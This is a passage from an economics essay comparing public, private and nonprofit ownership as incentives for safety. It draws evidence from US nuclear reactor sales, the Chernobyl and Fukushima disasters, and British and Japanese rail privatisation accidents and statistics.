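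A government that hires a company to run a facility can write safety requirements into the contract, but it can't foresee everything that matters. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, built a theory of ownership on this problem of incomplete contracts, with prisons as their main example. In their account, the owner is whoever has the right to decide what the contract leaves open, so a private company with a five-year right to run a government building counts as an owner for those five years.

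The facility's manager can work on reducing costs, which usually lowers quality somewhat, or on improving quality. A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone and keeps the whole saving, while the government bears the loss of quality. To be paid for an improvement, the owner has to negotiate with the government, and the model assumes they split the gain equally. A government employee needs permission for both kinds of change and gets half the gain from either, or less if the government can hire someone else to carry out the idea.

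The table gives the point at which each manager stops adding effort. One more unit of effort costs 1, and it either saves *c*′ in costs while reducing quality by *b*′, or improves quality by *q*′, net of costs. λ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how hard the government employee is to replace.

| | Stops cutting costs when | Stops improving quality when |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | *c*′ − *b*′ = 1 | *q*′ = 1 |
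| Private owner | *c*′ = 1 | *q*′/2 = 1 |
| Government owner | (λ/2) × (*c*′ − *b*′) = 1 | (λ/2) × *q*′ = 1 |

The private owner ignores *b*′, the harm that further cost cuts do to quality, and so cuts costs too far. Both managers do too little to improve quality, and the government employee does less than the private owner unless nobody could replace them. Private ownership is therefore always cheaper in the model, but its quality can be better or worse. Government ownership is better when cost cuts do a lot of hidden damage and either improvements matter little or government employees are nearly as motivated to make them. Hart and colleagues treat regulation as another kind of incomplete contract, so the argument also applies to a regulated utility.

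If the contract doesn't mention the $30 million safety measure, a contractor that drops it saves $30 million and adds $50 million of expected harm. Hart and colleagues exclude this case from their published model by assuming that a cost cut never does more damage than it saves. They acknowledge that real cuts might, and give the failure to train prison guards as an example. Including such cuts strengthens the case for government ownership, because a government that understood the damage would refuse to allow them.

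But the same contractor might offer to introduce the measure at a plant that lacks it. The net gain would be $20 million a year, so under the model's equal split the government would cover the cost and pay the contractor $10 million on top. This gives a private operator a reason to look for safety improvements.

The offer only works if the government can tell that the measure reduces the risk. The model assumes that both sides can observe quality, even though they couldn't prove it in court. That assumption is reasonable for fights between prisoners, but much less so for rare disasters, where a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Even without the measure, the plant has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster. Contractors will find it hard to get paid for a reduction in risk that nobody can see, while the saving from dropping a precaution appears in the accounts at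 once. So for disasters, private owners may be worse than the model implies.

Hart and colleagues also warn against confusing private ownership with competition. If buyers can judge quality and choose between suppliers, a company that cuts corners has to accept a lower price, and private supply works well. Rail passengers can't judge the risk of a collision, and the neighbours of a nuclear plant may not be its customers.

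### Would a nonprofit be more trustworthy?

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) that people use nonprofits partly because they can't judge what they are buying. Economists call this problem "contract failure". Someone who pays for a relative's nursing care, for example, may never find out whether the staff neglected the patient. A for-profit provider can reduce quality and pay the savings to its owners. A nonprofit can't distribute its surplus, so the people who control it have less to gain from cheating.

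In the worked example, a firm that skips the measure saves $30 million a year and adds $5 million to its expected liability, so it comes out $25 million ahead. It can pay that money to shareholders, while a nonprofit must keep it, which weakens the temptation to skip the measure but doesn't remove it. The nonprofit's managers might prefer to spend the $30 million on expansion, research or higher salaries. A nonprofit with an ambitious mission could be just as reluctant as a company to spend money on safety.

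*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) challenges Hansmann's argument and concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It objects to directly comparing how much nonprofit and for-profit managers personally gain from cheating. The objection is plausible, because a nonprofit manager who gains little from cutting corners may also lose little by being caught. However, nonprofits could differ in ways other than financial gain. Hwang and Lund argue in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* that a shared purpose can align managers and employees without shareholders to supervise them. That should help safety if safety is part of the purpose, but may not if the purpose is to deliver something quickly.

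Hansmann's argument works best when the people at risk are also the buyers, as hospital patients usually are. It applies less well to people who live near a nonprofit's laboratory, because they don't do business with the owner.

### Accidents also stop production

A profit-seeking owner has several reasons to neglect safety, but an accident can also destroy its equipment and income. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Dubin and Rothwell put the cleanup alone at about $1 billion, and the utility also arranged $412 million of credit to buy replacement power. The site's other reactor, which was undamaged, didn't restart until October 1985. In this case, the owner's own losses were a much stronger reason for care than its liability to the public. The opposite was true of Chernobyl, where the damage outside the plant was enormous.

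Small failures cost money too. Suppose the $30 million measure also prevents breakdowns that would cost the firm $40 million a year in lost sales. With the $5 million of expected liability, the firm now saves $45 million, so it buys the measure for profit alone.

A utility with regulated prices may not, because the $40 million saving would go to its customers. That leaves the utility with its $5 million, so it declines again. Real regulators usually pass on only part of the cost of an outage to customers. Dubin and Rothwell assumed that replacing a reactor's output would cost $510 million a year and that customers would pay 80% of it, leaving the utility to pay about $100 million.

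But a regulator can let the utility charge customers for the safety measure. If customers pay 90% of the $30 million, the utility spends $3 million to save $5 million, so it buys the measure. Price regulation can therefore make an owner more or less careful, depending on which costs customers pay.

The lost-output argument applies only to measures that keep the plant running. Better pumps may prevent both breakdowns and disasters, but a stronger containment building or a better evacuation plan adds nothing to sales, and some precautions reduce them. A week's shutdown to investigate a strange reading costs about $20 million at the $120,000 an hour that Davis and Wolfram calculate for a large plant. An owner paid market prices bears the full cost. The incentive that makes it maintain the pumps may also make it reluctant to stop when something looks wrong, which is the production pressure that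 worried Perrow.

### Government owners

A government owner has no shareholders to receive the savings from a skipped precaution, and it can raise taxes to compensate victims. If it counted all the harm in the worked example, it would buy the safety measure even without any savings from avoided outages.

But the officials who decide don't bear the harm themselves. The $30 million comes out of this year's budget, where it competes with spending that voters can see. A minister who expects to stay for five years faces about a 4.9% chance of a disaster in that time without the measure and 2.5% with it, so refusing it is politically safe about 95% of the time. A company executive who expects to leave in five years faces the same odds, so short tenure is a problem under private ownership too. Officials, however, may have promised a launch or an opening by a certain date, and a delay can hurt them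 even if nobody loses revenue.

Political goals can also affect safety indirectly. Hart and colleagues point out that politicians may use public facilities to provide jobs for supporters. The extra staff are expensive but might raise quality, which Hart and colleagues suggest is why some European state airlines offered excessively good service. If so, a private owner that dismissed the extra staff could save money with little loss of safety, or could remove people who turned out to matter for safety. Corruption can instead give politicians a reason to sell a facility, because in the model a dishonest politician can extract a larger bribe by selling it than by choosing its public manager.

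*Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, a reply to Hart and colleagues, attributes government managers' weak incentives to their lack of control over the facility and to softer budgets, which generally means that the government is more willing to cover a shortfall. Hart and colleagues simply assume that these managers are easier to replace. A soft budget could help or hurt safety, because a manager who expects a rescue has less need to skimp on maintenance but also loses less when the plant breaks down.

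### What the cases should show

These arguments make different predictions about the accident record:

| Argument | Who should be safer | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete contracts | Government owners, if cost cuts do hidden damage | After privatisation, costs fall and safety worsens where rules and inspectors don't reach |
| Judgment-proof owners | Owners with more to lose, whatever their legal form | Owners with few assets have more serious accidents |
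| Nonprofit trust | Nonprofits, if buyers are at risk and can't judge quality | Nonprofit hospitals do better on care that patients can't assess |
| Lost output | Owners who bear the cost of outages | Breakdowns decrease when an owner starts selling at market prices |
| Political pressure | Government owners with secure budgets and flexible deadlines | Public operators have more accidents when money or time is short |

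The incomplete-contracts and lost-output arguments can both be right about the same sale. A new owner might reduce breakdowns, which cost it money, while neglecting precautions against a disaster that would mostly harm other people. Sudden reactor shutdowns would then become less common, but the risk of a meltdown would not fall. Hausman's comparison of American reactors before and after their sale to merchant generators tests the lost-output argument fairly directly but the judgment-proof argument only weakly, because minor events rarely cost more than the owner can pay.

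When a government nuclear site changes contractors, the government covers the contractor's liability to the public both before and after the change, so the judgment-proof argument gives little reason to expect safety to change. If it does, fees, fines, management or gaps in the contract are more likely explanations.

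## American nuclear reactors sold to competitive generators

At the end of 1998, traditional utilities owned every power reactor in the United States. Several states then opened their electricity markets to competition and pressed utilities to sell their power plants. Davis and Wolfram count 36 reactors that went to merchant generators between 1999 and 2002, and another 12 between 2004 and 2007. Hausman writes that some policymakers feared the new owners would ignore safety, while others expected better management to make the reactors safer. The other 55 reactors stayed with their utilities. The same national regulator oversaw safety at both groups, so researchers have an unusually good comparison group.

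Because most of the sellers were investor-owned too, the sales are a better test of market incentives than of public against private ownership.

The state-owned New York Power Authority was an exception. In 2000 it sold two reactors, Indian Point 3 and James A. FitzPatrick, to Entergy, an investor-owned company. Two reactors are too few to draw strong conclusions from. At the industry average of 0.73 scrams per reactor-year, they would have about 15 scrams in ten years, and chance alone could easily raise or lower that number by four. A 15% improvement under the new owner would mean about two fewer scrams, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

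### More electricity from the same reactors

The clearest effect of the sales was higher output. Davis and Wolfram estimate that the sold reactors produced over 40 billion extra kilowatt-hours a year, worth about $2.5 billion at wholesale prices. Most of the gain came from fewer and shorter outages. The sold reactors kept improving through the 2000s, while output at the others stayed roughly flat. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) found the same effect with more years of data.

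Davis and Wolfram's abstract gives the gain as 10%, but NBER, the research organisation that issued the paper, gives it as 10 percentage points in its summary, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (2011). A reactor that would otherwise have produced 80% of its maximum would reach 88% under the first figure and 90% under the second. The detailed estimate is 10.4 percentage points.

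Because of the extra output, a reactor's safety record can look better per hour of operation than per year. A reactor that runs for 80% of the year operates for about 7,000 hours, and one that runs for 90% operates for about 7,900. If both have the same number of scrams in a year, the second has 11% fewer per hour. People who live next to the plant should care about the risk per year, but a government choosing between nuclear power and coal has more reason to care about the risk per kilowatt-hour.

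Output figures alone can't show whether the new owners were careful. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) reports that refuelling outages across the United States fell from a high of 80 days in 1997 to 33 days in 2017. Good planning can shorten an outage, but so can skipping inspections. To tell which happened, researchers need data on what went wrong at the plants.

It is also unclear which part of the change raised output. By 2011 the three largest companies controlled more than a third of American nuclear capacity, but Davis and Wolfram found that the growth in fleet size explained very little of the gain. Market prices and new managers are therefore likelier causes. Earlier schemes to reward utilities for good performance covered sixty reactors in sixteen states by the end of 1990, but researchers at the time found no consistent rise in output.

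### Hausman's four measures of safety

Hausman applied difference-in-differences to her four measures: initiating events (unplanned power changes, such as emergency shutdowns), fires, escalated enforcement actions and workers' radiation dose. She also allowed for differences in reactor size and technology.

Hausman found that all four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. Her individual estimates are imprecise because unsafe events are rare, but the pattern held when she varied the statistical model. She concludes that the merchants' record was, "if anything, better" than the utilities'. Her results are stronger evidence against a large deterioration than for an improvement.

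The four measures differ in how closely they are tied to the owner's income. An emergency shutdown stops sales immediately, so a merchant owner has an obvious reason to prevent one. A safety violation may not reduce output unless the regulator closes the plant. The fall in enforcement actions is therefore better evidence against corner-cutting than the fall in shutdowns, although it depends on what inspectors notice and choose to pursue. The radiation result is harder to interpret because workers receive much of their dose during refuelling and maintenance, so shorter outages could reduce their exposure even if nobody took more care.

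In a June 2011 draft, Davis and Wolfram also looked at scrams and found fewer at the sold reactors. The result fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.09), but it was precise enough to rule out an increase of more than 5%. Their daily records began only in 1999, the year of the first sales, so they had little data on scrams at these reactors under their old owners. They also counted many of the same shutdowns as Hausman, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker confirmation than it would be with separate data.

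Hausman's explanation is that merchant owners improved management and maintenance to avoid costly lost output from shutdowns, and that these improvements raised both output and safety. She did not measure this cause directly, but it fits the output data well.

### The dispute over emergency shutdowns

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the evidence on initiating events. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods, they found much smaller and less significant effects. The effect of the sales became insignificant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*, published in the same volume of the journal.

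The smaller sample is unlikely to explain the whole change, although it does make any effect harder to detect. Suppose 48 sold and 55 unsold reactors average 0.73 events per reactor per year, for eight years before the sales and eight years after. If events are independent, an apparent reduction has to reach about 20% to be statistically significant. Removing two of the later years raises that threshold only to about 22%. So either the original estimate was close to the threshold, or the sold reactors had unusually few events in 2008 and 2009.

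An effect that depends on those two years is a poor basis for a confident claim that market prices make reactors safer. The improvement could still be real, since the median sale was in 2001 and new maintenance practices may take years to take effect.

Lei and Tsai's criticism concerns initiating events, so it doesn't directly overturn Hausman's results on fires, enforcement or radiation. They also didn't find that the sales made reactors more dangerous, so the dispute is over whether safety improved or stayed about the same.

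Evidence from a broader set of events suggests that safety improved at the reactors that were sold. In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, Benson (2022) counted the safety reports that American operators filed with the regulator from 1984 to 2020. These reports cover events such as unplanned shutdowns, failures of safety equipment and operation outside the plant's technical limits. Operators filed about 17–20% fewer reports for reactors that utilities had sold to competitive generators than for other reactors, a statistically significant difference.

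Benson warns against reading this as a causal effect. The paper was mainly about licensing, and it compared different reactors in the same year instead of following each one through its sale. The sold reactors had performed worse before they were sold, which should have counted against them in this comparison. But a count of reports can also fall because an operator reports less.

These differences between owners are small compared with the improvement across the industry. In the mid-1980s, operators filed an average of about five reports a month per reactor. Since 2001 they have filed about one per reactor every three months, a fall of more than 90%. Utilities and merchants evidently had much in common, including the regulator and decades of experience with the same designs.

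### Where the incentive could fail

Hausman stresses that her result depends on a strong regulator. In the late 1990s the NRC, under its chair Shirley Jackson, introduced a new oversight programme. Inspectors found dozens of problems at several reactors, and long shutdowns followed. The two-reactor plant in Davis and Wolfram's example earns about $840 million a year, so losing one reactor for a year would cost its owner about $420 million, which is a powerful reason to fix problems before an inspector finds them. If the regulator couldn't close a plant, many of the same problems would cost the owner nothing until something broke.

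The Price-Anderson Act limits what a reactor's owner pays for a disaster. Hausman therefore considers the private incentive for safety inadequate and says strict safety rules are always necessary, so her findings don't support selling reactors and relaxing inspections at the same time.

California's regulators worried about the same incentive in 1988, when they began paying Pacific Gas and Electric for each kilowatt-hour from Diablo Canyon. Critics argued that the company might put output ahead of safety, so the regulators created an independent safety committee for the plant. As Benson describes, the committee can investigate and hold public meetings, but it can't order the company to do anything, because only the federal government regulates nuclear safety.

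Hausman thinks her result also might not apply to a plant close to retirement. Suppose a repair costs $20 million and prevents $5 million a year in expected lost sales. Ignoring interest, it saves $50 million over ten years, so the owner makes the repair. If the plant will close in two years, the repair saves only $10 million, so the owner skips it and the neighbours face the extra risk for those two years.

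Some evidence suggests that the reactors that close are worse, though not necessarily that owners neglect them. After adjusting for industry-wide trends, Benson found that reactors retired between 2000 and 2020 had filed 8.5% more reports than those still running at the start of 2021. This difference covers all the years they operated, not just the last few, so unreliable plants may be the first to close. To detect neglect, researchers would have to check whether a plant's own record worsened after its owner decided to close it.

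Since Hausman's study appeared in 2014, states such as New York and Illinois have paid struggling reactors to stay open. By her reasoning, a subsidy should improve safety if the owner expects it to last, because it restores the future profits that make repairs worthwhile. A subsidy that might end next year would help much less. Restarting a closed plant raises a further problem, because an owner that plans to demolish a reactor has little reason to preserve its equipment. Entergy closed the Palisades reactor in Michigan in 2022, and the next owner, Holtec, later set out to restart it. The reactors in Hausman's study had not been through a similar closure and restart, so their record is a poor guide to how safely Palisades would run.

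### Publicly owned reactors

Perrow's preference for state-run plants needs a different test, a comparison of publicly owned and investor-owned reactors. Some American reactors belong to public bodies, including the Tennessee Valley Authority and utilities in Nebraska and Washington state. In Benson's data, investor-owned reactors had 14–21% more safety reports than publicly owned ones, depending on the statistical model. Perrow would expect a difference in this direction, but it was not statistically significant. The range of uncertainty around Benson's highest estimates runs from about 2% fewer reports to nearly 50% more.

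In one of Benson's models, an investor-owned utility files about 120 reports for every 100 from a similar public owner. Applying the 17.5% reduction associated with a sale to a merchant lowers that figure to about 99. If the data count merchants as investor-owned, as seems likely, merchants and public owners filed reports at about the same rate, and investor-owned utilities with regulated prices filed the most. That would fit the lost-output argument better than the general claim that profit makes owners careless. But the calculation multiplies two uncertain estimates, so it is only suggestive.

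Long shutdowns may also make public owners look safer than they are. An idle reactor has fewer ways to produce a reportable event, but Benson kept reactors in the data during long shutdowns because there was no complete list of those shutdowns. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a public owner, kept its Browns Ferry 1 reactor closed from 1985 to 2007. It may deserve some credit for not running a reactor that wasn't ready, but that isn't evidence that it runs reactors safely.

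The regulator's scrutiny may matter more than the type of owner. Operators later filed fewer safety reports for reactors that had taken longer to get an operating licence. The average wait was about 82 months for reactors whose applications came after a 1971 court ruling forced stricter environmental reviews, compared with 21 months for those licensed before the ruling. Benson's estimates imply that an increase of this size goes with 42% fewer reports, roughly twice the difference between types of owner. This is also a correlation, so it doesn't prove that longer reviews made the reactors safer. But if a comparison of owners ignored licensing, an effect of regulation could easily look like an effect of ownership.

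### Comparing countries

Perrow also claimed that Europe's largely state-run plants appear safer than American and Japanese ones. International data are much better on reliability than on safety. Benson's 2019 study classified reactors in 38 countries by whether their majority owner was public or private, whether they sold into a competitive market, and whether their owner also ran the electricity network. Market reforms were associated with large gains in reliability in the United States and Canada but modest or no gains elsewhere, so a competitive market evidently doesn't always improve a reactor's performance.

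The type of owner may explain little about reactor reliability, as France's record shows. Researchers writing in 1993 found that French reactors were more reliable than American ones. They credited standard designs and a single national company that could pass lessons from one plant to another. But in 2009–2018, American reactors were available 92% of the time and French ones 73%. The French state was the main owner throughout, so public ownership alone can't explain both the early lead and the later deficit.

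Incentives can improve without private ownership. Benson cites a study of Indian states that moved coal plants from their electricity monopolies into separate companies, which the states still owned. Unplanned outages fell by 25%. Coal plants differ from reactors, but the example suggests that clearer responsibility for a plant's results can help even under government ownership.

Safety is harder to compare because countries report different events. French operators report about 12,000 events a year and classify 600 to 800 of them as significant for safety, but hardly any appear in the international INES database, according to *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*. France had 58 reactors when that study appeared, so each averaged 10 to 14 significant events a year. An American reactor files about four safety reports a year. Neither the national counts nor the INES database can fairly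 test Perrow's claim, because the roughly threefold difference between the counts could reflect reporting rules rather than danger, and the database omits most of the French events.

Britain comes closer to a direct test, because it sold most of its newer nuclear stations to private investors in 1996. American researchers studied three deregulated industries, including British nuclear power, and found no evidence of widespread safety lapses resulting from deregulation, according to edie's environmental news report *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*. That is mildly reassuring, but the risk of a rare disaster could change moderately without widespread lapses.

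### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The two worst reactor disasters happened under different types of owner. The Soviet state owned Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded in 1986. Tokyo Electric Power, an investor-owned company, ran the Fukushima plant, where three reactors melted down after an earthquake and tsunami in 2011. One disaster under each type of owner is too few to establish a rate, because the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of events, given one observed, runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. Either type of owner could be many times more dangerous than the other and still have had one disaster.

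The disasters are more useful as illustrations of how each type of owner can fail. Chernobyl was not run for profit, but it still faced pressure to produce electricity. A grid controller in Kiev asked the plant to keep supplying power, which delayed a planned test by several hours and left it to a night shift that had not prepared for it. The reactor also had a design flaw that could briefly increase its power when operators inserted the control rods to shut it down. Soviet specialists had observed this effect at another plant in 1983, but nobody properly warned the operators at Chernobyl. The state designed, ran and regulated the reactor, so no independent body could insist on a proper warning.

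Tokyo Electric's engineers calculated in 2008 that a tsunami at Fukushima could rise more than 15 metres, far above what the plant's defences could withstand. Managers asked for further study and did not build higher defences. The prospect of lost output gives an owner little reason to build a sea wall, and a wall would hardly have affected the number of scrams, fires or enforcement actions before the tsunami arrived.

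## British and Japanese railways after privatisation

Railways offer a more direct comparison of public and private ownership than the American reactors do, because Britain and Japan both privatised state railways. Perrow also classed rail as a linear system, which implies that an operator should be able to prevent most accidents.

Both governments reorganised their railways before they sold them. Britain replaced British Rail with roughly 100 organisations. Railtrack received the track and signals and hired contractors to maintain them, while some 25 companies ran the passenger trains. In 1987 Japan split Japanese National Railways into six regional passenger companies and a freight company. Each passenger company kept its own track, so, unlike in Britain, the same company ran the trains and looked after the rails.

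Both countries reorganised their railways before selling them to private investors. Britain sold Railtrack and handed over the first passenger services in 1996. Japan sold shares in the larger companies over many years, and the state sold its last shares in JR West, which runs trains around Osaka, only in 2004. But Evans counts everything from 1994 in Britain and 1987 in Japan as "after privatisation". Two of the British accidents he counts, at Cowden in 1994 and Ais Gill in 1995, happened while the state still owned both the track and the train operators. His results therefore cover the reorganisation and the sale together.

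### Accidents compared with the old trend

Evans calculated how many accidents each railway would have had if its trend under state ownership had continued. Under British Rail, fatal train accidents (collisions, derailments and overruns) had fallen by 5.0% a year per train-kilometre. Fatal personal accidents, in which a train typically strikes someone who is not trespassing, had fallen by 3.6% a year. Japan's train accidents, fatal or not, had fallen by 5.0% a year.

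The table combines British results from the OECD review with Japanese results from *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013). The standard error measures how much the difference could vary because of chance and uncertainty about the trend. A difference usually has to be at least about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant.

| | Actual | Expected | Difference (standard error) | Significant? |
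|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, fatal train accidents, 1994–2003 | 9 | 10.8 | −1.8 (5.0) | No |
| Britain, fatal personal accidents, 1994/95–2002/03 | 209 | 319 | −110 (26) | Yes |
| Britain, fatal collisions with road vehicles, 1994–2003 | 28 | 43.5 | −15.5 (11.4) | No |
| Britain, serious train accidents, mostly non-fatal, 1994/95–2002/03 | 915 | 1,146 | −231 (55) | Yes |
| Japan, all train accidents, 1987–2006 | 331 | 452 | −121 (70) | No |

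Every count is lower than expected. The falls in British personal accidents and serious train accidents are each more than four times their standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain them. The fall in fatal train accidents, which dominated the argument over privatisation, is much smaller than its standard error.

Japan had 27% fewer accidents than expected, but the difference falls just short of statistical significance. The actual count of 331 has a standard error of 18. Most of the uncertainty is in the expected count of 452, which has a standard error of 68 because Evans had to extrapolate a trend from 16 years of data over the next 20. He also tested for a sudden change in 1987 and estimated an 18% drop with a standard error of 10%, again just short of significance.

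The growth of the Shinkansen, Japan's high-speed network, could also have lowered the accident rate after privatisation without any line becoming safer. The Shinkansen had almost no train accidents, and its share of train-kilometres grew from 5% in 1971 to 18% in 2006. Evans therefore repeated the analysis for conventional lines alone. The result barely changed, so the growth of the Shinkansen doesn't explain it.

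Evans doesn't claim that privatisation prevented any of these accidents, and he is right not to, because some of the later fall in personal accidents may be due to decisions made before privatisation. British Rail, for example, had started fitting central locks to carriage doors in the early 1990s, which stopped passengers from falling out of moving trains. The figures are still good evidence against a large, general deterioration in safety after privatisation.

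Trends elsewhere also suggest that much of the improvement had little to do with ownership. Evans estimates that fatal train accidents per train-kilometre fell by 6.3% a year between 1990 and 2009 in the European Union, where the largest continental railways remained state-owned. His estimates for Britain (5.5% a year, 1967–2003) and Japan (6.5%, 1971–2006) are similar, although the periods differ and the Japanese figure includes non-fatal accidents. All these countries adopted better signalling and trains.

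### The deaths at Ladbroke Grove

One British indicator did get worse. According to OECD figures, 59 people died in train accidents between 1994 and 2003, compared with an expected 39.6. A single collision at Ladbroke Grove in west London, which killed 31 people in October 1999, accounts for the excess. Without it there would have been 28 deaths in eight accidents, or 3.5 per accident, slightly below the long-run average.

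The excess of 19.4 deaths has a standard error of 28.9, so it isn't close to statistically significant. Three British train accidents between 1967 and 2003 each killed more than 30 people, and two of them, at Hither Green and Clapham Junction, happened under British Rail.

Evans finished an earlier analysis of these accidents, *Fatal train accidents on Britain's mainline railways* (Evans, 2000), shortly before the Ladbroke Grove collision. He left the main text unchanged to avoid judging with hindsight, and added a postscript. Even with Ladbroke Grove included, he estimated that Britain could expect just over one fatal train accident and just under four deaths a year.

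He sees no specific link between privatisation and the severity of the collision, because British Rail would have been running the same types of train. That is a reasonable view of why so many people died, but the cause of the collision is a separate question. The official inquiry discussed the companies involved at length when it examined that cause.

### What the inquiries found

Critics of the British sale had expected trouble where one company's responsibilities ended and another's began. The OECD review lists the main fears: that nobody would define the new responsibilities clearly, that safety information would get lost between organisations, and that inexperienced or profit-seeking firms would take less care. The inquiries into three accidents found examples of most of these problems.

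At Southall in 1997 an express operated by Great Western Trains passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The express had a device that sounds a warning in the cab as the train approaches a signal at caution or danger, but it was faulty and staff had switched it off. John Uff, who led the public inquiry, blamed the driver for missing the signals. He also criticised Great Western for failing to get the device repaired, and Railtrack for having no rule against running trains normally without it. The train and the line also had trial equipment that could have stopped the train automatically, but it wasn't switched on.

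At Ladbroke Grove, a Thames Trains driver who had qualified about two weeks earlier passed a red signal and collided head-on with an express. Drivers had passed the same signal at danger eight times since 1993. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, found that Railtrack had repeatedly failed to act on the problem and that Thames Trains, a separate company, hadn't trained the driver adequately for that signal. He also criticised the Railway Inspectorate, a government body, for not pressing Railtrack harder. British Rail had designed the awkward track layout before privatisation, so not all of the blame belongs to private companies.

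The derailment at Hatfield in October 2000 is the clearest case of divided responsibility. A cracked rail broke under a fast train, and four people died. Railtrack owned the rail, Balfour Beatty had the contract to maintain it, and a third company, Jarvis, was supposed to replace it. People knew the rail was in poor condition, and a new one had been lying beside the track for months, but nobody had slowed the trains. The official investigation concluded that Balfour Beatty had managed inspection and maintenance badly and that Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty.

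Hatfield fits the incomplete-contracts argument well. Railtrack had paid another firm to maintain its track but couldn't easily check the work, and it had lost some of the engineering knowledge needed to notice that the maintenance was going wrong.

Japan's worst rail accident after privatisation happened in April 2005, when a JR West commuter train entered a curve at Amagasaki, near Osaka, at about 116 km/h, where the limit was 70. It derailed and hit an apartment building, killing 107 people including the driver. He had overrun the previous station and was more than a minute late. According to the official investigation, he probably braked late because he was listening to the conductor report his mistake by radio. JR West sent drivers who made mistakes to retraining that many experienced as a punishment, and the investigators thought his fear of it had distracted him. JR West competed with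 another private railway for passengers on the route, and the timetable left little slack. The curve had no working system to slow a speeding train.

JR West ran both the track and the trains, so this accident can't be blamed on fragmentation. It is a case of production pressure, because the company had made the driver, who was responsible for watching the speed, afraid of a delay of about a minute.

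None of these four was a system accident in Perrow's sense, which is consistent with his classing rail as a linear system. A driver passing a red signal, a cracked rail breaking and a train going too fast round a bend are all foreseeable failures with foreseeable results. In three of the four cases, people also had specific warnings about the signal, the rail or the faulty device, which makes the companies' failures harder to excuse.

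### Why the statistics and the inquiries can both be right

The journalist Christian Wolmar used detailed accounts of Ladbroke Grove and Hatfield to argue that neither accident would have happened under British Rail. Evans accepts that this is plausible, though nobody can prove it. He replies in the OECD review that inquiries can only investigate accidents that happened, so they cannot cover the other accidents British Rail might have had instead if it had survived.

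If fragmentation caused three of the nine fatal train accidents after 1994, the other six would compare with the 10.8 that the old trend implied. Something else, such as better equipment, new management or luck, would then have prevented about five. Evans's total can't show whether this happened. With a standard error of 5.0, it also can't rule out that privatisation caused a few extra deaths that nothing offset.

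British Rail had its own organisational failures. The Clapham Junction collision of 1988, which killed 35 people, began with a loose wire left by a technician who had taken one day off in thirteen weeks. The inquiry criticised working practices at British Rail, which was state-owned and had no shareholders. It is unfair to judge the privatised railway's failures against an idealised British Rail.

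Southall, Ladbroke Grove and Hatfield, the accidents that ruined the reputation of privatisation, were the only fatal train collisions, derailments or overruns in Britain between 1997 and 2001. Evans (2020), in *Fatal train accidents on Britain's main line railways*, puts the rate of such accidents in those years at 1.2 per billion train-kilometres, about a quarter of the rate in 1987–1991 and the lowest for any five-year period in his records up to then.

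But counting accidents also leaves out how severe they were. Japan had nine train accidents in 2005, half as many as in 2004, and Amagasaki was one of the nine. Evans's analysis gives it the same weight as a derailment in which nobody was hurt. The favourable Japanese result is therefore almost no evidence of whether the new companies were more or less likely to have a catastrophe.

### From Railtrack to Network Rail

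The Hatfield crash led to Railtrack's collapse. The company didn't know how many other rails were cracked, so it imposed speed restrictions across the network and began replacing track on a large scale. Smith (2004), in *Are Britain's railways costing too much?*, calculates that the whole industry's annual spending rose by £2.9 billion, or 47% after inflation, between 1999/2000 and 2001/02. The government put Railtrack into administration, a form of insolvency, in October 2001. Network Rail, which had no shareholders, took over a year later, and official statisticians reclassified it as part of the public sector in 2014.

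Railtrack was only partly responsible for the bad track. Railtrack and Network Rail both claimed that British Rail had invested too little for long periods, and the rail regulator thought investment had also been too low in the first years after privatisation. Both companies were asking for more money when they said this, and Network Rail funded Smith's research, which are reasons for some caution. Still, a rail can take decades to wear out, so an accident under one owner may result from a previous owner's low spending.

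American railways support the idea that a railway's finances can matter more to safety than who owns it. The main ones were always private, but during the 1960s they were in financial trouble and neglected their track while running heavier freight cars, and broken rails caused a sharp rise in derailments. After Congress let them set their own prices in 1980, profits recovered and fatalities fell. Ian Savage, whose study the OECD review describes, credits both the improved finances and a stronger safety regulator, which made sure the railways spent some of the money on track and trains.

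Network Rail brought track maintenance back in-house soon after it took over, which removed the kind of contract that had failed at Hatfield. Evans's later series covers the years that followed:

| Period | Owner of the track | Fatal train accidents | Per billion train-km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1991 | British Rail | 10 | 4.7 |
| 1992–1996 | British Rail, then Railtrack from 1994 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 1997–2001 | Railtrack | 3 | 1.2 |
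| 2002–2006 | Network Rail from October 2002 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2007–2011 | Network Rail | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2012–2019 | Network Rail | 0 | 0 |

The rate of fatal train accidents fell by 7.4% a year from 1967 to 2019, with a standard error of 0.9%. This is faster than the 5.0% a year British Rail had achieved. Britain had no fatal train accidents between 2008 and 2019, but would have had about seven if British Rail's trend had continued.

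Network Rail's ownership is hard to credit for the improvement because private companies ran most of the passenger trains throughout these years. A more specific explanation is the Train Protection and Warning System, which applies the brakes if a train passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. Until the end of the 1990s, Britain had about four fatal accidents a decade in which a train passed a red signal into the path of another. After the railway installed the system, there were no such accidents up to 2019.

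Parliament and the regulator required the railway to install the Train Protection and Warning System, overriding the judgement of both public and private managers that such systems were not worth their cost. By Evans's account, the safety benefits are usually worth much less than the systems cost, even by the standards that governments apply to road safety, so a private owner would have had little financial reason to buy one. British Rail, a public owner, had tested a more thorough system after the Clapham Junction accident but did not install it across the whole network because of its cost.

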